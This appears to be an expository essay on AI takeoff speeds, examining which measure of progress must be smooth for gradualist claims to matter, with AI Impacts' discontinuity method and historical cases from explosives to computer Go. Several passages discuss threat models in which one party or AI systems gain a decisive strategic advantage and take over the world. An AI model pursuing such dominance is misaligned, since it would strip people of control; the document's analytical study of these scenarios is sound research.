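# Which measure of AI progress must be continuous for claims of gradual progress to matter

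## The claim of gradual progress and why it needs a metric

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word more narrowly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), for the transition from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. One chapter covers how fast that transition might be, and an online reading group discussed it in *Superintelligence 6*. The wider sense suits the dispute better because much of the disagreement is about the years before any machine reaches human level.

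Some people expect a small group to make a breakthrough, after which its system soon outclasses everything else. Others expect progress to be spread across a large firm or the whole economy and to speed up step by step. The economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Ten years later, the researcher Paul Christiano had become its best-known defender, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

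The word "gradual" conflates smoothness with slowness. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that about three years would separate AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, from AI able to do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson allows that takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity. The word "continuous" also doesn't have its mathematical meaning in this debate, since even the most violent takeoff can be drawn as a continuous function of time if the time axis is fine enough, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out.

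Gradualists claim that AI will reach and pass human level without a large jump above the earlier trend. This claim is incomplete until someone specifies which trend. Computing power, test scores, company revenue and the balance of military strength each have their own trend, and these trends need not change at the same time.

### Two texts of February 2018

In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, Christiano argued that people will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before they work out how to build the powerful one, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world. His opponents, as he described them, expect economic growth to go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between. In a shorter companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he made his view testable by predicting that the world economy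 will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He called this "slow takeoff". The label misleads newcomers, because a world economy that doubles in four years would be growing several times faster than it does today, and because his view has AI causing large effects earlier, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems, than the rival view does.

The other text, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), came out a day earlier from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace led. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The group first asked how often any technology leaps far ahead of its past trend, measuring each leap in years of earlier progress, and concluded that leaps of more than about ten years seem rare. It then considered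 eleven arguments that AGI will be an exception, ranging from the gap between humans and other hominids to the possibility that an AI will improve itself ever faster. None of them convinced the group, but it called the matter an open question. Grace announced the list the next day in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), explaining that she had made it because the debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She added that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time.

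The arguments for smooth progress from Christiano and AI Impacts overlap a good deal, and readers have tended to treat them as one, but they use different measures. The checkable version of Christiano's claim is about world output, whereas AI Impacts used a "progress metric" that depended on the case, such as chess ratings or explosive power per unit of mass.

### Boats and islands

One of the eleven arguments shows why the choice of metric matters. AI Impacts observed that boats may improve steadily, but at some point the improvement determines whether a crew can reach the next island.

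Suppose the best boats can travel 40 kilometres, builders add 2 kilometres a year, and the nearest island is 59 kilometres away. After nine years the range is 58 kilometres and the island is out of reach. After ten years it is 60, and people land. Anyone plotting the boats' range would have predicted every figure correctly, including the last. A plot of the number of islands within reach would be just as accurate, but it would stay at zero for nine years and then jump to one.

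The step comes as much from where the islands are as from the boats' range. If there were islands at 41, 44, 46, 49 kilometres and so on, the number within reach would also rise a little every year or two. So even if range rises smoothly, we need to know how far away the islands are to tell whether the number of reachable islands will rise smoothly too.

AI Impacts considered the boat example as a reason to expect jumps but judged it weak, because people put more effort into reaching a threshold that promises a large reward, which tends to offset the sudden gain. The strength of that reply depends on economics and the historical record. However, it concerns only how often jumps occur in the things people value. Even if it is right, the same history can be smooth in one quantity and abrupt in another.

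### From computing power to strategic capability

AI progress can be measured by several quantities, which form a rough chain. The first is resources, meaning money and computing power (usually "compute"). Developers use resources to improve technical performance, which means a lower training loss (a measure of a model's errors on the data it learns from) or a higher test score. Better performance makes a system useful to the extent that people want what it can now do. Once people put useful systems to work, those systems affect revenue and eventually world output. The last quantity is strategic capability, the ability to prevail over rivals by military, economic, technical or political means.

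Smooth growth in one quantity does not guarantee smooth growth in the next, because each quantity depends on the one before through a relation that may be flat in some places and steep in others. Even with no threshold or jump anywhere in the chain, the first and last quantities can grow very differently. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that each quantity grows as the square of the one before it. There are four steps from resources to strategic capability, so the last quantity grows as the sixteenth power of the first, and doubling compute multiplies it by 65,536. If each quantity instead grew as the square root of the one before, the same doubling would raise the last by about 4 per cent. The real relations are surely less regular, and the boat's threshold is the extreme case of a steep one.

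At each step, there is a reason why one measure might grow steadily while the next jumps. The usual worry about the step from resources to performance comes from biology. Small differences in brain size may go with large differences in particular skills, such as inventing new theories in physics, so steady growth in hardware might produce what looks like a sudden jump in skill. AI Impacts answered that if extra hardware improved skill that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it long before the final stage of development.

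Steady gains in performance may not bring steady gains in usefulness, because many tasks need every part to work. Half a word processor, to use the group's example, is not a useful forerunner of a word processor. Its example of the self-driving car is more instructive. A car has to be good enough at everything before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Its skill at spotting bicycles could have grown evenly for years in testing, while the safety of cyclists improved abruptly when such cars became common. People can soften the effect by combining human and machine abilities, as drivers already do when they navigate by computer, but not every machine ability can be used this way.

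The next link runs from capability to impact, which Davidson separates into "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff". He defines his 20 per cent threshold by what AI *could* readily automate, not by what employers have automated, and he expects deployment decisions and various bottlenecks to affect impact much more than capability. Abrupt progress in capability may have a gradual impact, or the reverse. AI Impacts gives the example of a firm that writes a better audio player. The firm can copy it onto every machine at almost no cost, but people switch gradually because most already own a player that is nearly as good.

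Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom discussed the last step, from economic strength to the power to prevail, in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), years before the 2018 texts. The group considered an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this far too demanding, because a project that matched the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need half the world's economy. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm take theirs. On these arguments, a project might gain military strength without half the world's economy, or dominate economically and still be unable to protect its assets, but neither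 participant had data to settle how far economic and strategic strength can differ.

Even at a single link, whether progress counts as gradual can depend on the choice of measure. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, one participant in the later debate thought it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value one gives to AI research compared with other mental work.

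### Why continuity seemed to matter in 2018

People have argued for a decade about whether AI progress will be gradual largely because of what a discontinuity could lead to. AI Impacts listed three things that a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make more likely. The first is that some party gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else in the world. The second is a single important "deployment" event, when one system goes into use and so much depends on it that people ought to plan for that moment above all. The third is other very sudden and surprising events.

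The group wrote that the first two items on its list arguably require some large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is. If that is right, evidence of smooth progress is a reason to prepare less for a sudden seizure of power and more for other dangers. But the list begins with discontinuity "by some measure", and the group did not say which measure. A jump in the number of copies of a program and a jump in military strength would both qualify, though they don't matter equally to whether anyone can take over the world. The third item is similarly unclear, since what surprises people depends partly on which quantity they were watching.

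Members of the 2014 reading group had already looked for a historical case of decisive advantage. One proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men under Cortés, and again under Pizarro, brought down large empires. Others objected that European diseases and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. However much each factor contributed, European ships and weapons had improved over centuries, but the two societies met suddenly, and a curve of European technology would not have shown that.

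Grace did not think the inference was airtight. She thought advanced AI could let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world "without a step change in anything", though this seemed less likely to her, and she left the arguments for another time. Christiano's 2014 comments suggest one way this might happen. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Such changes can be fast without being discontinuous, just as Everest is steep without a break in its slope.

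For Christiano in 2018, the question of gradual progress mattered mainly because it affects what the world will be like when powerful AI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he pictured AGI arriving when "everything is already going crazy" because weaker systems have transformed the economy. His opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. Plans made for one world may be useless in the other. If progress was gradual, he expected it to become obvious well before any catastrophe that AI was going to transform the world, giving researchers some time to try different approaches to safety and policy-makers time to understand and respond. He did not find this very reassuring, because it would all happen within a few years while the world was changing very quickly, and he thought people could easily fail unless they had prepared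 in advance.

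## How a discontinuity is defined and sized

Anyone who says that AI will pass human level without a large jump needs a way to tell large jumps from small ones. The most explicit procedure comes from AI Impacts, which in 2018 defined a discontinuity as a technological advance that pushes some metric substantially above what people would expect from extrapolating past progress. The group measures a discontinuity's size as the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that actually passed. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. From 2015, different people investigated its historical cases in different ways, and in 2019 the group tried to make their methods consistent.

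### Turning an advance into years

The investigator first chooses a metric. Even a machine as simple as the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, could be measured by how much cotton it gins per minute in a laboratory, how much each worker gins in a day, what it costs to produce a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or how many workers it injures. AI Impacts mostly used whichever sensible metrics it could find data for. It left out those that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to a street where one household had just discovered the cheapest shop. It also looked for technologies that people had suggested as discontinuous, so its collection probably has more large jumps than a random one would.

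For each data point, the investigator then decides how far back the relevant trend goes and whether it is linear (growing by the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage). For example, if a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the investigator might judge a new record in 1992 against linear progress since 1967. AI Impacts calculates the past rate as the average between the first point of the chosen period and the last point before the new record. It doesn't fit a line through all the points, so the rate depends on only those two.

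For a linear trend, the calculation is:

size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the previous value

In the group's example, a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms, so the gain is ln(new value ÷ previous value) and the rate is the average yearly increase in the logarithm.

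Because the calculation subtracts the progress expected from the past trend, catching up to that trend doesn't count. If a metric that had been rising 2 units a year stood still for a century and then gained 200 units in a day, the size of the discontinuity would be zero, since steady growth would have brought it to the same place. The jump would still surprise anyone who had got used to the standstill.

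*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), where AI Impacts collected its historical cases, describes the size of a discontinuity as how many years early the progress appeared. The group reports an advance only if its size is at least ten years, and it calls a discontinuity of a hundred years or more "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the advance clearly departs from an established trend. When the earlier data points are few or scattered, a new one can be decades ahead of the best guess without being much evidence of a break in the trend.

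The group's example in 2018 was the rating of the best chess programs, where it found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) described the chess record as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 was eye-catching. These are probably the same advance. If so, the same group can measure even a smooth series twice and get slightly different answers. Both figures are well below the ten-year threshold.

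A ten-year discontinuity requires a much larger improvement in some technologies than in others. An advance that comes one year after the previous record must contain eleven years of progress to qualify. That means a 38 per cent improvement if the metric had been growing by 3 per cent a year, but a 2,048-fold improvement if it had been doubling every year. AI Impacts measured discontinuities in years because it needed a common unit for technologies as different as bridges and explosives. So in a field that moves as fast as AI, enormous changes could happen within a single year without producing a ten-year discontinuity.

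The calculation breaks down if a metric has never moved. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, and since the past rate was zero, the size of the discontinuity is infinite. AI Impacts excludes these jumps because every metric that begins at zero has one. The exclusion could matter for AI, since AGI might be the first entry on several scales besides "number of AGIs", and first entries can start high. The first aeroplane, for example, could barely fly but was already 40 feet wide. The group replied that an important new scale usually falls under a broader, older one. If AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, the change should also show up in something people had measured before, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for anything people can sell, though the group admitted that it may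 not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

### How the choice of trend changes the size

Suppose the longest range of any boat is 10 kilometres in the first year and grows by 10 kilometres a year, reaching 100 in the tenth. In the eleventh year, somebody builds a boat that can travel 200 kilometres. On a linear trend, the 100-kilometre gain would have taken ten years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 9 years. On an exponential trend, range grew by an average of 29 per cent a year and would have taken about 2.7 years to double, so the discontinuity is 1.7 years. The table adds two other defensible ways of treating the same boats, one that starts the exponential trend later and one that measures the area of sea within reach, which grows as the square of the range.

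| What the investigator measures | Form and start of the trend | Past rate | Size of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Linear, from year 1 | 10 km a year | 9 years |
| Range | Exponential, from year 1 | 29% a year | 1.7 years |
| Range | Exponential, from year 7 | 13% a year | 4.8 years |
| Area within reach | Linear, from year 1 | 3,456 sq km a year | 26 years |

AI Impacts uses rules of thumb to choose a trend. It treats a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upwards, leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases, and starts a new, faster trend after two discontinuities in a row. These rules narrow the range of answers, but the result still depends on the metric. The boats' range rises in a straight line, so it gets a linear trend, while the area within reach curves upwards and would probably get an exponential one. If the last boat had been able to travel 220 kilometres, the group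 would have reported an 11-year discontinuity in range. The discontinuity in area would have been about 2 years, too small for the group to report.

This freedom can be abused. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a commenter who thought nuclear weapons really were a discontinuity complained about people who pick the time window and metric to fit a narrative. The complaint partly applies to AI Impacts, which relies on researchers' judgement about which trend fits, though it publishes the rates it used.

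Some trends limit in advance how large a discontinuity can be. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. If that date is twelve years away, the trend reaches every finite value within twelve years, so no advance made today can be more than twelve years early. This is why the steamship *Great Eastern*, which Grace put at about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Christiano regards AI as a further step in economic growth that is already hyperbolic. Someone who extrapolates this way and thinks the steep part of the curve is near will hardly ever find a large discontinuity, whatever happens.

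### Literal jumps, excess over trend and changes of slope

"Discontinuous" can mean a literal jump, where a quantity goes from one value to another without passing through those in between. It can also mean progress far above the past trend, which is what AI Impacts measures, or a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Literal jumps survive a change of units. Suppose that a metric leaps from *a* to a higher value *b*, and that someone replots it using a strictly increasing continuous function *g*, such as the logarithm or the square of a positive number. The new curve leaps from *g(a)* to *g(b)*. Since *g* is strictly increasing, *g(b)* is still higher than *g(a)*, so the gap remains. Where the old curve had no gap, the new one has none either, because a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous. No rescaling of this kind can create a literal jump or get rid of one. (The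 number of islands within reach of a boat isn't a rescaling of this kind, because it stays flat between islands.)

The size of an excess over trend, however, can change when the metric is rescaled. In the boat example, squaring the range turned a 9-year discontinuity into one of 26 years. The size changes because people fit a new straight line or exponential to the rescaled figures instead of squaring the old trend line, and a straight line in kilometres is a curve in square kilometres. If the investigator squared the trend line along with the data, the 200-kilometre boat would still be 9 years early. So when two metrics depend on each other in a fixed and smooth way, a dispute about which had the larger discontinuity is a dispute about the shape of the trend.

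The literal sense of "discontinuity" is useless for historical data. A projectile passes through every height on its way up, so there are no literal jumps in altitude. Grace conceded this in a note about pellets that went into space in 1957 and kept moving away from Earth. Her group avoided the problem by measuring the height an object had reached after a set period, usually about a year but one day for the pellets. She called the choice somewhat arbitrary, and other periods would have given jumps of other sizes. A list of records has the opposite problem. Each record stands until someone beats it, so every new entry is a literal jump, even if it beats the last by a millimetre.

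A change of slope can have larger effects than a sudden jump without producing a literal jump or a large discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula. Suppose a metric rises by 10 units a year until it reaches 100 in the tenth year, and by 30 units a year from then on. The formula gives a size of 2 years for the first of the faster years, and less for each year after that as the average rate catches up. By the twentieth year the metric stands at 400, which is 20 years ahead of the old trend. If the only surviving records came from the first, tenth and twentieth years, the formula would give a single discontinuity of 20 years. Sparse historical data therefore tends to make a change of slope look like a jump.

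This is the most important of the ambiguities for AI, because the usual argument for very rapid progress is about slope. AI systems help to build better ones, which help more. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which might do 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5 or 50 per cent, and an AGI could do all of it. In 2018 AI Impacts accepted that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But it added that if growth sped up enough, quickly enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. Someone who keeps updating the trend with new data may never find an advance far above it, even while progress becomes hundreds of times faster.

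### Calendar time, spending and compute

So far the horizontal axis has been calendar time, but one can also plot progress against the money or compute that developers put in. Suppose a test score gains 10 points with every doubling of compute, and the leading developers have doubled their compute once a year for a decade. Then one developer uses 16 times as much compute as last year's leader, which is four doublings, and scores 40 points more. This is four years of progress in one year, so it is a discontinuity of three years when plotted against calendar time, but it is exactly on trend when plotted against compute. If the developer had gained the same 40 points through a better design, with only the usual doubling of compute, the advance would have been three years ahead of trend on the time plot and three doublings ahead on the compute plot.

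In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, someone suggested that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Fan Hui, was a case of one project leaping ahead by a huge margin. Barnett had the impression that it was a discontinuity in Go. His best guess was that DeepMind had simply invested far more money in the game than anyone else, so the jump in performance may have come from a jump in attention. He didn't think AlphaGo was much evidence about AGI, because he expected such funding gaps to be much smaller for systems with economic value. Another commenter replied that if AGI were much nearer than most people suspect, the field might look like Go, with only one group trying seriously, but he found this implausible because it would require a sudden jump in capability in the near future that nobody could detect in advance.

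The same discussion quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had looked at earlier forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend. But that trend came from small teams with modest hardware, and he thought people should have expected some extra improvement once somebody put in much more effort, data and hardware. He did not think it obvious that AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for these factors, partly because hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously.

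Which axis to use depends on the purpose. A forecaster who can see how much developers are spending should plot progress against spending or compute, since this makes some surprises predictable. A regulator who wants to know how long there will be to react needs calendar time, because a sudden increase in spending shortens that time even when it fully explains the faster progress. If progress is smooth in compute, we still need to know whether compute itself might jump, and Barnett's argument about funding gaps is an attempt to answer that.

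### Duration and other definitions

Bostrom uses calendar time differently, to classify takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, this takes decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that he cared about duration because he thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems do what people intend.

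How long a takeoff lasts is independent of whether it is continuous. Suppose that 600 is human level and 1,000 is superintelligence on the metric that jumped from 600 to 800. If progress returns to 2 units a year after the jump, the last 200 units take a century. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition but contains a discontinuity of 95 years, which is close to AI Impacts' threshold for a large one. A metric that has doubled every day for as long as anyone has measured it would go from 600 to 1,000 in about 18 hours, which is a fast takeoff with no discontinuity. Bostrom's definition also leaves out the disputed years before human level. Some critics would prefer to compare the takeoff's length with the work needed to make the systems safe, though nobody knows how to measure that work.

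*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues, with only weak confidence, that a smooth takeoff would on average take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would already be helping to produce more AI along the way. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. The argument depends on how much the weaker systems actually help.

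Barnett leaves duration out of his definition. He calls takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from past progress and no single project leaps far ahead of all earlier ones. In his example, generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making program, produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photographic ones by late 2018. He counts this as continuous because each paper made a small improvement on the last and used more compute.

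His definition combines a condition about the trend with one about a project's lead over its rivals, and either can be met without the other. If someone published a discovery that let every laboratory improve tenfold overnight, the trend would break but no project would be ahead of the others. Or one firm could pull steadily away from its rivals while the best available system stayed on trend. Barnett recognises something close to this second possibility, since he thinks a nation or company could gain a large strategic advantage in a continuous takeoff. He doesn't say which metric should be used to measure an AI's competence, or how far above the trend a project has to be before its progress stops being continuous.

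Other writers reserve "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden step either in capability or in the rate at which capability improves. They call progress "fast but continuous" if it follows one steep curve, such as a hyperbola. This definition includes abrupt changes of slope, which AI Impacts' ten-year threshold can miss. However, it only works if people agree on how many modes there are. Some people see world output over the past ten thousand years as a single hyperbola, while others see a long period of slow growth that the Industrial Revolution interrupted. The definition also sets no minimum size, so even a tiny step would qualify.

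Some writers distinguish between a break in the curve, its steepness, and the amount of clock time that passes. These distinctions allow for cases that simpler labels hide, such as progress so smooth and drawn out that people get used to each change and don't notice the danger until late. These writers say that what counts as a break, as fast, or as a short time should depend on the purpose. But they usually apply all three distinctions to a single curve called "AI progress" without saying which metric it plots.

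## What past technologies show about the choice of metric

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected historical cases, each with a named metric. In some of them, the same invention was a huge leap on one metric and unremarkable on another.

### How the group chose its cases

AI Impacts collected suggestions for possible jumps from its own researchers, online searches and the public, which it offered a bounty in 2015. It ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, though Grace gave the number as 37 at the start of her announcement of the results.

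Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Only 63 separate events produced the 88 discontinuities, since one tall building can break several height records at once. Ten of the events were robust discontinuities of more than 100 years, and five were robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 departed from the group's best guess at the trend, often by more than a century, but the earlier data was too patchy for the departures to be remarkable.

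These are the ten large, robust events:

| Event | Metric | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Weight of the largest ship | 407 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
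| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
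| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace thought much of the data was somewhat unreliable and expected more work to change many details, but she would have been surprised if it had added or removed more than three of these ten.

### Explosives by weight and by price

The usual measure of an explosive's power is its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years before 1945, the best figure doubled twice, from roughly 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had a figure of about 4,500. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes eleven doublings, or more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gives about 7,000 years. Other ways of fitting the trend give more than 3,000 years.

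Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so even a poor nuclear explosive would have been far ahead of the best chemical one. The group therefore doubted that the jump happened because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to run.

The result is different if the metric is cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, the other main ingredient of many wartime bombs, cost about $5,600 for the same explosive energy. The group estimated the price of a nuclear explosion from an anecdote in which the pilot Charles Sweeney, asked just before take-off what his bomb had cost, answered about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or nearly $17,000 per ton for a bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. Spreading the whole $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, over the nine bombs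 that existed by the end of 1946 gives $111,000 per ton.

On these numbers, the first nuclear weapons gave no more explosive power per dollar than conventional bombs. This evidence is weak, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive filling, while the nuclear prices cover much more, which makes conventional bombs look cheaper by comparison. The group also had no long series of prices, so it could not calculate the size of any jump in years of progress. Nuclear explosives later became much cheaper. An American plan from 2013 to build 3,000 weapons for $60 billion works out at about $400 per ton, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

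In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) argued that energy per dollar may be the better measure of progress if the goal was cheap explosives rather than light ones. She thought it plausible that progress is continuous in whatever people care about most, and took the nuclear case as some support for this. But armies also care about weight, because an aircraft can carry only so much. Someone tracking only the cost of explosives would have had no warning that a single bomber could soon destroy a city.

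### Warships and towers

While nuclear weapons show the effect of changing the metric, Royal Navy warships show the effect of changing the trend and keeping the metric fixed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* covers the navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876. It measures them by tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity from a ship's length and width, and by displacement, the ship's weight. If the trend is taken to be linear at first and exponential later, tonnage jumped more than ten years ahead of it eleven times, and displacement did so six times. The largest jump on both measures was the *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, which was 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 59 in displacement.

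If the growth was hyperbolic, there are no discontinuities on either measure. The group noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in nearly a straight line, reaching zero in about 1869. On such a curve, each doubling of size takes an eighth as long as the one before. The *Royal George*, at 2,047 tons, appeared in 1756, 113 years before the line reaches zero. A ship twice that size should have appeared about 14 years before that date, in 1855. The *Duke of Wellington*, at 3,759 tons in 1853, and the *Victoria*, at 4,116 tons in 1859, both came close to this.

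The right curve removes the discontinuities from the record of ship size, so a naval planner using it need not have been surprised by any new ship, even the *Warrior*, which was nine years early. But the same curve predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869, which didn't happen. The group didn't know why ship size would have grown this way, and it understood exponential growth to be much more common in technology.

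On an exponential trend, the civilian steamship *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the warships in tonnage and 407 in displacement, but its lead nearly vanishes on a hyperbolic trend. A simpler measure is how long other ships took to catch up. For length, they took 41 years, according to Nuño Sempere's study of the ship. This measure doesn't need a past trend, though nobody could have used it in 1858.

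The ship was a commercial failure. Its owners expected its first American venture to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. The relevant measure for the owners was the return on their money, and by that measure the largest ship in the world was a step backwards.

Whether progress looks discontinuous can depend on which competitors are counted. When the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time. The first figure is so large because the all-time record had hardly risen since the Egyptian pyramids, the tallest of which was not surpassed until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The trend in standing structures has discontinuities of its own. Rouen Cathedral was more than a century ahead of that trend in 1876, although it was shorter than the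 all-time record.

### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten large events come from the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which AI Impacts measured separately for passengers, messages and military payloads.

Ships held the transatlantic passenger speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from North America to Ireland in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner. Flight speed itself improved more steadily. Its records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. As Grace pointed out, if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships at most. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft had to complete the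 crossing to set a transatlantic record, so, as in the example of the boats and the islands, 16 years of improvement in speed entered the series at once when they had enough range.

The intercontinental missile had to be a jump for a similar reason. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's payload series, from 1945, flew at 288 knots. Any missile able to make the crossing in the 1950s would therefore be hundreds of years ahead of the trend. Grace thought that someone tracking rockets and aircraft separately could have predicted the jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster and working out when they would have the range.

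However, the missile counts only in the payload series. AI Impacts' passenger series includes any craft that would very probably have delivered a living person. It contains seven discontinuities of more than ten years of progress. Only two of them, Columbus's second voyage and the 1919 flight, exceed a century.

Whether the telegraph counts as a discontinuity depends on the length of the message. The 1858 transatlantic cable sent 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, this was a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But a 1,400-word letter would have taken nine or ten days, about as long as by fast steamship, so for long letters the cable was no improvement. AI Impacts also looked at a broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it covers. This measure showed no discontinuity of more than ten years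 between 1840 and 2015, and neither did the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018.

### Computer Go

AI Impacts had singled out one AI case as especially important. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's request for somebody to check whether recent Go programs were a discontinuity in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware". Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. The completed case studies include chess but not Go.

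In the earlier test-score example, the jump came entirely from either extra computing power or a better design, but a jump can also come from both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best Go programs gain 100 points a year, 60 from a yearly doubling of computing power and 40 from better programming. Suppose a new program then gains 400 points in one year, using 32 times as much computing power as the last one.

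Measured by date, the program's 400-point gain is four years of progress in one, a discontinuity of three years. Measured by hardware, five doublings explain 300 of those points. The remaining 100 represent two and a half years of better programming, so the discontinuity shrinks to a year and a half. Accounting for research spending may remove the rest. If a single programmer wrote the earlier programs and a team of 15 equally productive people wrote the new one, the team should have needed only two months to gain those 100 points. They took a year, which is slower than this estimate predicts.

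A jump of three years is too small for AI Impacts to report, but it can matter a lot to the players. If the old program was rated 200 points below the human champion and the new one is rated 200 points above, the share of games won against the champion rises from about one in four to about three in four.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the case of AlphaGo in a written discussion that September. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. He said one could find gradual precursors of its methods, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He took this as evidence against a step in Christiano's argument, from "there was a slightly worse system earlier" to "that system had a slightly smaller effect".

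Christiano proposed measuring progress in Go by how fast Elo rises with time or with research spending. He expected the result to be "completely fine", though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. He thought one would need to know how strength depends on spending to predict what happens when a large team at DeepMind takes over from a single programmer. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to this change, and put the jump at only "a few years".

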